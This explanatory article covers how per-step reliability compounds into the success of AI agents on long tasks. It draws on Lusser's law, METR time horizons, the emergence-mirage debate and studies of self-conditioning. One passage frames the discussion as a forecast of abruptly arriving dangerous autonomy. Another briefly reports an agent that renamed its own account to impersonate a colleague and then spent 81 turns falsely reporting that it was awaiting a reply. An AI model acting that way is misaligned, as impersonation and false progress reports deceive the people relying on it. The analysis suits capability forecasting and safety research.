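# Per-step reliability and the success of AI agents on long tasks

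## Agents, steps and the multiplication rule for reliability

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions with tools over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to text. By itself, the model can only write text, so developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and runs a loop. Each time round the loop, the model reads the goal and the record so far and writes its next action, then the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes tests of this kind in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text.

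Unlike a chatbot answering a single question, an agent has to get many things right in a row, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. This matters commercially because much of the money in AI may come from long jobs that people would otherwise do themselves. If a long task succeeds only when every step does, a small improvement in per-step reliability could turn an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. This also matters for safety, because the same would be true of harmful tasks.

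### Why the probabilities multiply

A step is one action or decision that the task needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent checks each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, applies any discounts, and picks a flight based on cost and travel time.

Arranging a whole work trip takes about twenty steps. The agent must read the conference dates from an email, check them against the calendar, search for flights, drop those that land too late, check the baggage allowance, apply the company discount, pick a flight, enter the traveller's name as it appears in the passport, enter the date of birth, pay, and save the ticket. Then it must search for hotels near the venue, check the cancellation terms, pick one within budget, book the right nights, and pay again. Finally, it must find a train from the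 airport, buy the ticket, put the times in the calendar, and send the receipts to the accounts department.

Suppose the trip counts as a success only if all twenty steps are right, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, given that it got the earlier ones right. That 95% is its per-step reliability, p. Each step introduces an error into 5% of the trips that were correct until then, so of 1,000 trips, about 950 are still correct after the first step, 902 after the second, 857 after the third and 358 after the twentieth. Although the agent rarely fails at any single step, its end-to-end success, S, the probability that it completes the whole task correctly, is only about 36%.

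For a task of n steps, the rule is S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or S = pⁿ when every step has the same reliability. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the longer form, with a separate probability for each step, and applies it to household robots that must cross several rooms and handle several objects. The longer form matters because real steps are rarely equally hard. If a task has nineteen steps at 99% and one at 60%, perhaps because of a badly designed payment page, end-to-end success is just under 50%, and perfecting the nineteen easy steps would raise it only to 60%.

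If a task needs every step, its probability of success is exactly the product of the probabilities that each step is correct given the steps before it. This holds whether or not the steps influence each other. *SAGE-32B* (2026), which presents a language model for agent work, defines the factors this way. The common objection that the rule assumes independent steps, which an agent's steps plainly are not, applies when somebody measures an average accuracy per step and raises it to the power n.

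That shortcut can greatly overestimate or underestimate the success rate. In the twenty-step trip, for example, each step is correct in 95% of runs. If the errors always occur together, so that a run is either flawless or wrong at every step, 95% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, and these errors are spread evenly across the twenty steps, no run succeeds. The same per-step average is therefore compatible with any end-to-end success rate from zero to 95%, and independent errors would give 36%.

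Per-step reliability also depends on how researchers score a step. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the agent updates its state correctly from the previous one, even if the previous state was already wrong. By that measure, an agent that misreads the conference dates and then books a hotel for the wrong dates has done the hotel step correctly, even though the trip is ruined.

The other assumption is that errors are final. An agent that notices the wrong date in the calendar and rebooks the flight has made an error and still succeeded, so the simple product would understate its chances. Sinha and colleagues assume constant, independent accuracy and no self-correction in their own calculation, which they say is for intuition only. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the formula "only a baseline", because agents can recover from errors and because errors can depend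 on one another.

### The size of a step is a choice

The trip could be divided into more or fewer than twenty steps. If the work were grouped into five stages of four steps each, the agent would get each stage right about 81% of the time and the whole trip right about 36% of the time, as before. If "pay" were split into a dozen clicks and keystrokes, the per-step figure for those actions would be well above 99%, though the agent would be the same. A claim such as "this agent is 99% reliable per step" is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows how big the steps are.

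Ord (2025) makes the same observation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, with time in place of steps. On the simple model he examines, an analyst may treat an hour's work as a single task or divide it into shorter ones, such as four quarter-hour tasks. The agent is equally likely to complete the whole hour either way, provided the analyst gives each task the success rate for its length.

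### Lusser's law and the O-ring theory

Engineers knew the multiplication rule long before AI agents existed. They call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who had worked on the V-1 flying bomb. Under this law, the reliability of a system whose components must all work is the product of the components' reliabilities. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection* places Lusser's work on the law in Huntsville, where he joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in 1953, whereas Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the wartime V-1 programme.

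The later date cannot fully explain this, because Carhart had already done the multiplication a year earlier in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (1952). A missile with 50 components that are each 99% reliable works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 of them works about 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated how often each part may fail if the whole missile is to fail no more than 5% of the time. The limit is about 1% if the engineer divides the missile into five parts, but only 0.1% for fifty parts.

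The law's early forecasting record is a reason for some caution. According to Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, Lusser's calculations led him to announce that von Braun's plans for reaching the Moon would fail. NASA's own early estimates for the Apollo programme were also far too pessimistic, which Jones attributes to overly conservative component failure rates. The multiplication was correct, but a long product magnifies any error in its inputs. Someone who estimates each part's reliability at 99% when it is really 99.9% will greatly underestimate the reliability of a system with several hundred parts.

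Economists know the idea from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer models production as a series of tasks that must all go right for the product to keep its full value, and treats a worker's skill as roughly the chance of doing a task without a mistake. Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output and wages. He offers this as part of the explanation for the income gap between rich and poor countries.

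### Task length and time horizon

Analysts can divide a task into steps however they like, so step counts are a poor way to compare different kinds of tasks. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals have the relevant skills but are new to the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the code would probably need less time.

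An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take a human two hours. The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can handle, not how long it can run unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

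The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would not call a thousand one-hour maths problems a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The multiplication rule would also apply to the thousand maths problems if every answer had to be right, but we would not learn much about long work from them. Sinha and colleagues use "task length" for the number of steps, so their figures and METR's are in different units.

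The assumption that longer tasks contain more places to fail links steps to hours. Ord uses it to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot complete a two-day task simply by working a second day. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. By the 50% standard, it can do the one-day task but not the two-day task, even though Tuesday's work is no harder than Monday's.

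A time horizon alone does not show that an agent fails because random errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, which would fit that explanation. It might instead always complete one half of the tasks and never the other, because the second half requires something it does not know, and that would not fit. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running the same task several times.

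### The argument in three parts

The argument that dangerous AI agents might appear suddenly combines the multiplication rule with the measurements. It consists of three claims, and evidence can support or weaken each one separately.

Under the multiplication rule, end-to-end success rises steeply as per-step reliability improves. On the twenty-step trip, raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% raises the agent's chance of success from about 36% to about 82%. The arithmetic is undisputed, but whether it describes real agents depends on whether their error rate stays steady over a long run, whether errors come in clusters, and how often agents correct their errors. Researchers can test all of this directly by giving an agent a long task made of easy steps and recording where it fails.

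Another claim is that measured time horizons already show this steep rise. The horizons that METR reports have grown roughly exponentially, as one might expect if agents were making fewer and fewer errors per step. But horizons would also lengthen if newer models had learned to do things that older ones could not do at all. In the trip example, that would mean improving the one step at 60%, or at zero, while the other nineteen stayed the same. Growth alone therefore cannot distinguish between these explanations. It helps to know how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, since the multiplication rule predicts a particular curve, and whether the results carry over from tidy test tasks to ordinary work.

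People conclude that dangerous autonomy, the ability of an agent to carry out a harmful multi-step project without human help, could arrive abruptly. "Abruptly" means with little time between the first clear sign of the ability and the point at which it works well enough to cause serious harm. This conclusion does not follow from the other two claims without further premises. Even if success rises steeply with per-step reliability, it can rise gradually over time if reliability improves slowly over several years, and people may then have many failed attempts to learn from.

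How reliable a harmful agent has to be depends on whether its user can keep trying after a failure. Someone who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed once is dangerous even at a success rate too low to be useful to an employer, whereas a project that a single visible failure would expose needs a much higher rate. Finding that the pⁿ formula is wrong would not be reassuring in itself. If agents beat it because they are good at catching their own mistakes, they could complete long harmful projects at a per-step reliability at which the formula predicts almost certain failure.

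## How small gains per step change the success of a long task

An agent whose per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but makes only a tenth as many mistakes. For long tasks, the error rate is a more useful measure than reliability. If p is the per-step reliability, the per-step error rate is e = 1 − p, and the multiplication rule for a task of n equally hard steps becomes S = pⁿ = (1 − e)ⁿ.

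Taking logarithms gives ln S = n × ln(1 − e). When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so ln S ≈ −ne, which gives S ≈ exp(−ne), where exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. The quantity ne is the average number of mistakes the agent would make in a run if it continued after each one. An agent that averages one mistake per run has about a 37% chance of making none, whether the run has 100 steps with a 1% error rate or 1,000 steps with a 0.1% error rate. The approximation is slightly too high when errors are common. For 100 steps at a 5% error rate, it gives 0.67%, while the exact answer is 0.59%.

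The table below uses the exact formula.

| Per-step reliability | Per-step error rate | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 95% | 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a 100-step task, an agent with 95% per-step reliability succeeds about once in 170 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9%, nine times in ten. Someone who tested only single steps would see scores of 95%, 99% and 99.9%, and might reasonably think progress had almost stopped. This is the "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues.

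### The longest task an agent can complete

Solving the same equation for n gives the length of the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability of success: n = ln S / ln p, or about −ln(S)/e. With 99% per-step reliability, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, an 80% chance at 22 steps and a 90% chance at 10 steps. With 99.5% reliability, the lengths are 138, 44 and 21 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the longest task at every success level.

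Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gets the same result measuring task length by human working time instead of steps. His model has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given no failure so far. Halving the hazard rate doubles every time horizon. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under nine minutes.

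Sinha and colleagues also calculate how much per-step reliability would have to improve for the 50% horizon to keep doubling at regular intervals. From a horizon of one step, reliability would have to rise from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, while the last, which brings the horizon to 64 steps, requires only about one. The length of tasks can therefore keep growing exponentially even as the gains per step shrink.

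### The 22-fold rule

To go from completing a task 10% of the time to completing it 90% of the time, an agent has to reduce its per-step error rate about 22-fold, which takes 4.45 halvings. At 10% success, it averages 2.30 mistakes per run (because exp(−2.30) = 0.10), and at 90% success it averages 0.105. The number of steps cancels out when we divide these averages, so the required reduction is the same for a 100-step task and a 10,000-step one.

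When errors are rare, each halving of the per-step error rate raises the task's success rate to about its square root. An agent that starts at 10% success reaches 32% after one halving, then 56%, 75%, 87% and, after the fifth, 93%.

The rise looks much more abrupt on a chart with per-step reliability along the bottom, as the next table suggests.

| Steps in the task | Reliability needed for 10% success | Reliability needed for 90% success | Gap in percentage points | Fall in the error rate |
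|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 98.95% | 19.5 | 20-fold |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.89% | 2.2 | 22-fold |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.989% | 0.22 | 22-fold |

(The figure for ten steps is slightly lower because the approximation is less accurate at high error rates.)

For the 1,000-step task, nearly the whole rise happens within about a fifth of a percentage point at the far right of the chart, where the curve looks almost vertical. If we redraw the chart with the logarithm of the error rate along the bottom, a longer task shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. This is because success depends on n × e, so making the task ten times longer has the same effect as making the error rate ten times higher.

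The better chart to use depends on how reliability improves over time. If reliability rose by the same number of percentage points each month, agents would go from almost always failing a very long task to almost always completing it in a very short time. If developers instead cut the error rate by the same proportion each month, this change would take equally long for tasks of every length, but would start later for longer tasks. Steady gains in percentage points cannot continue for long because reliability stops at 100%, whereas the error rate can keep halving. The multiplication rule holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to work out whether the rise takes weeks or years. That depends on how long developers take to halve the error rate.

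The success rate also rises unevenly. Halving the per-step error rate raises success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and halving it again raises success to 1 in 10. Going from 90% to 99% takes 3.4 halvings. A tester with only a hundred tasks would probably see no successes until the agent was within a couple of halvings of a 10% success rate, and might wrongly conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

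### The argument that sudden abilities are a mirage

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models that answer single questions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger models have it. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3 failed at it, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could suddenly do it. Some researchers worried that larger models might also acquire dangerous abilities without warning.

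*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. A language model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. In the paper's arithmetic example, each token is a single digit, and the usual test awards a point only if every digit of the answer is right. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the same multiplication rule that applies to steps gives an answer of L digits a probability of pᴸ of earning the point.

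They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the digits that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. For an answer of L digits, each with a chance p of being right, this averages about L × (1 − p). Suppose the answer has five digits, and the chance of getting each one right rises in equal steps from 50% to 70% to 90%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the proportion of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

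To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, two at a time. When answers had four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased under all-or-nothing scoring, but the same outputs improved smoothly under edit distance. Using many more test questions, the researchers also found that even the small models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring, which the earlier tests had been too small to detect.

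The 22-fold rule suggests another reason why the rise looked so sharp. The two largest models tested had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. If the error rate per digit fell in inverse proportion to model size, the entire climb from 10% to 90% could happen between those two sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a cause of apparent jumps, along with the choice of score and the shortage of test questions.

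Schaeffer and colleagues also had evidence from outside arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities on a list compiled by Wei appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's team also created jumps on purpose. Their small image classifiers improved smoothly with size at reading handwritten digits, but when the team gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

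Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. He and his co-authors were more cautious in the paper. They wrote that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

### When only complete success counts

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is the right one for many tasks. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Any partial credit would be arbitrary. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

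Performance that improves smoothly under one partial-credit score may not do so under another. Wei and colleagues had already found three BIG-Bench tasks on which performance jumped under partial-credit scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can themselves produce sharp jumps. BLEU multiplies its scores for matching single words and runs of two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero.

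In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak accepts the argument about scoring but not the conclusion that all sudden abilities are mirages. He compares the model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He argues that many reasoning tasks have such a hurdle because they consist of a chain of smaller tasks, and a mistake in any one can throw off the rest.

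This reply seems right about outcomes. If an agent gets nineteen of twenty steps right but books a trip in the wrong name, the traveller doesn't get 95% of the trip's value. A traveller who needs all twenty steps therefore gets a real benefit when the agent's success rate jumps. Other long tasks are useful even when partly wrong. If an agent writes twenty sections of a manual and gets nineteen right, its employer can fix the last one. So whether the jump is real depends on what people need from the task.

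But the smooth measure can help testers predict a real jump before the agent has succeeded once. An agent that attempts a 100-step task fifty times with 95% reliability per step will most likely never succeed. Those fifty runs still contain 5,000 steps, enough to estimate the 5% error rate and calculate that halving it would raise success to about 8%.

Such forecasts need accurate inputs. Ten mistakes in 1,000 steps suggest an error rate of 1%, but with so few mistakes the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. At those rates, the chance of success on a 100-step task would be about 50% or 27%. The forecast would also be wrong if one mistake made others more likely. Forecasting is also difficult because, as Barak notes, we often do not know how to divide a task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

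The partial score must also track the outcome people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that edit distance correlates poorly with fully correct answers on a word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved steadily with model size at first and then levelled off. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict all-or-nothing scores.

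### What later work found

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. After correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, they found that −ln(accuracy) falls as a power of training compute: −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark.

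This has the same form as S ≈ exp(−ne), with the average number of mistakes falling as compute grows. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy on a given benchmark therefore always takes the same multiple of compute, which would be about 480 if α were 0.5. The scores follow a gradual, predictable S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues used smaller training runs to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, and were off by about two percentage points on average. Their largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. When fitting the curve, they left out models that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Their method is therefore good evidence that forecasters can predict how accuracy will continue to rise once it has started rising, but weaker evidence that they can predict when the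 rise will start.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On four of the twelve tests, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The researchers tried smoother scores on two of these four tests, and the probability models gave to the correct answer followed the same pattern. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) treats work linking abilities to loss as evidence that abilities are predictable, but Du and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted the improvement just by extending the flat part of the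 curve.

Luck also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the average score rose fairly smoothly because more models joined the successful group, but the most common score jumped. The split remained with a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains one large model at a time would see only the jump, not the smoother rise in the average.

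Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the models for the cause. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed near zero for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Between the same two versions, the model learned new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version from just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. Each task was to predict a single token, so all-or-nothing scoring of a long answer cannot explain the jump. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

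Gaining a single skill can greatly improve an agent's success on a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an agent is 99.9% reliable on 99 of them but cannot do the other one at all. Its success rate is zero. If the next model can do the missing step with 99.9% reliability, the success rate rises to about 90%, with no improvement on the other steps. The shortcut of raising average accuracy to the power of the number of steps would have given the earlier agent a 33% chance of success.

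## What happens to per-step accuracy over a long run

The shortcut pⁿ assumes an agent is as reliable on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a long task made up of easy steps.

At the start, the model reads a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs, and the sequence of words is the plan. The model can therefore fail only at carrying out the plan, which the researchers call execution. Sinha's team suspected that models which fail on longer versions of simple puzzles know what to do but make mistakes while doing it. Others had argued that such models cannot really reason.

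Seven models from the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma3 family (4 to 27 billion) each did the task 100 times and had to answer without showing any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. An agent with a constant 99% reliability per step would take 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B's result implies an average per-step reliability of at most about 95.5% over the 15 turns.

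The first turn is a little easier than the rest, since adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. But the models were nearly perfect at only looking up numbers and at only adding pairs of numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models seem to struggle to keep track of a changing total while doing something else, which testing each skill separately would have missed.

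Within each family, larger models lasted for more turns, even where the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. The researchers did not try to fit a formula to the trend because they had at most four sizes per family. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model helped only slightly.

### Separating past mistakes from a long history

The accuracy of individual turns also fell during the run. The researchers' scoring ignored errors inherited from earlier turns, so those errors could not have lowered the scores directly. The model became less accurate either because the text was getting longer or because of the mistakes in it.

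To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha's team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what proportion were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the history. This decline was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. Adding wrong answers to the history reduced accuracy further, even in these very large models, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because language models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text, which for a record full of errors is another error.

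Self-conditioning doesn't change end-to-end success if a single mistake ruins the task, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 10% afterwards. Over 100 steps, it averages 4.3 mistakes per run, instead of the one it would average if its error rate stayed at 1%, and its average accuracy is 95.7%. Raising that average to the hundredth power predicts a success rate of about 1%, but the true rate is still 37%, because 37% of runs contain no mistakes. Only the decline that occurs with a correct history lowers p in the multiplication rule. Self-conditioning matters when the task tolerates a few mistakes, when the agent might otherwise repair them, or when a harmless slip makes a serious one more likely.

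The effect may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha's team read published notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, because the team looked for notes that mentioned repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

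### What thinking changes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task rather than producing a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

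Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, since the checks filled up the context window and sometimes contained new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. A separate test measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, even the very large models failed beyond about six words. With thinking, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Assuming a constant error rate, that is about one mistake in 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 9,800 for GPT-5.

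These lengths cannot be compared with the 15 turns above, which used a 50% threshold and one word per turn. The single-turn test also does not force a model to work through the steps in sequence, because it can add a list of numbers in any order. The models tested date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026.

Other work suggests that thinking does not fully solve the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models write less working and check it less often when the input contains a lot of extra text. Telling the models to check everything again narrowed the accuracy gap between inputs with and without the extra text, but the checks were less effective when it was present.

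In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b calculate an MD5 hash, a standard code computed from a piece of text. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. It could do this when it could see its earlier working, but its success rate collapsed when Pai and Xian removed that working. Sinha's thinking models did well with their earlier working deleted, but this result shows that deleting it can't be a general remedy.

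### Which steps get worse, and when

The failures in the MD5 test do not fit a constant error rate either. Of 105 runs through one provider, 21 gave the correct code, 13 gave a wrong one and 71 gave none, though some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Nearly half of those 71 stopped within the first 24 calls. If runs had kept ending at that pace, only about 4% would have finished, but about a third did. Seven long runs also skipped exactly the same eight of the procedure's 64 rounds. The risk was concentrated near the start and at one particular place. (Across METR's tasks, too, the hazard rate appears to fall as tasks get longer.)

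A run can also get harder as it goes on. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step bookkeeping task with thinking turned off. At each step, the model had to number a record, add two figures, and say whether it had seen the record before. Serval scored the three parts separately. Over 20 runs (8,000 steps), the model never got the numbering wrong, and its error rate for the sums stayed at about 0.4%. But its error rate for spotting repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

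The model was no worse in the second half than in the first at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier. Its accuracy fell because it missed repeats from much further back, which could occur only late in the run, and increasingly mistook new records for old ones. An average over all three parts would have hidden that one part got worse while another never failed.

Serval also added 10 to the record number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every later step would be correct under Sinha's scoring, because the model added one each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true number before each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

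*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) separates inherited errors from new ones in a running-sum task. In one 64-step run, 19 answers were wrong because the model lacked a number it needed, 26 because an earlier wrong answer had carried forward, and none because of faulty arithmetic.

In real agent work, the first serious mistake often comes early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure, which occurs at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If the error rate were constant throughout a run, the median would be that early only if the agents had about a 2% chance of success. But failed runs often continue long after the original fault, which makes it look earlier as a share of the run. In one example from the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner",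 sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An AI model also did the tracing, and the sample contains no successful runs, so we cannot calculate the error rate at each stage from these figures.

A single fixed error rate does sometimes fit the results. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines additions with 15 places where a model is prone to mishandling the carried digit. For some models, the results matched a formula in which each of these places has the same, independent risk of error.

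Long runs also change how models fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each question and split their errors into a part that was the same every time and a part that varied from run to run. The varying part grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting, even between runs of the same software task. This suggests that many failures in long runs come from chance slips, as the multiplication rule assumes, rather than from a skill the model always lacks. It is not evidence that accuracy falls, because software runs with many actions had similar average scores to those with few.

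### Training on long tasks

A model's reliability late in a run also depends on its training. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained on four-stage tasks completed all tasks of that length, but only 25% of eight-stage tasks and no sixteen-stage ones. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history, its accuracy after the fourth stage was 69% on the eight-stage tasks and 50% on the sixteen-stage ones. These figures measure p directly, and earlier mistakes can't explain the drop because the supplied history contained none.

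Training on longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but successes become rare as tasks get longer because per-step success rates multiply. With 90% reliability per step, a model would complete 59% of five-step tasks but only about one in 190 fifty-step tasks. If it learns only from whether the whole task succeeded, it then has few successes to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length, and that starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which actions were good. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that the same good action may lead to success in one run and failure in another because of what happens later, and that this noise can grow exponentially with task length.

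In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of length by building tasks that required the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. When they shortened the tasks by letting the agent bundle several actions into one or by setting intermediate goals, training became more stable and performance improved on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation.

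Models that Kim's team trained in this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks. This is compatible with the Qwen3 model's failure beyond four stages, because Kim and colleagues are comparing training methods, and a method can carry over to longer tasks better than its rivals while still losing accuracy on them. Their result also makes the choice of step size useful in practice, since an agent that takes fewer, larger actions has fewer decisions to get right.

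### A falling p over 100 steps

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines over a long run, but we can still calculate the effect of a given decline. Suppose two agents each have a 1% chance of making an error on the first step. As long as a run has no mistakes, the first agent's error rate stays at 1%, while the second's rises steadily to 5% at step 100.

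| Steps completed | Success with a steady 1% error rate | Success with an error rate rising from 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

A tester who used only ten-step tasks could hardly tell the agents apart. From the second agent's 89% success rate on those tasks, the tester would predict that it completes 30% of 100-step tasks, about six times the true rate.

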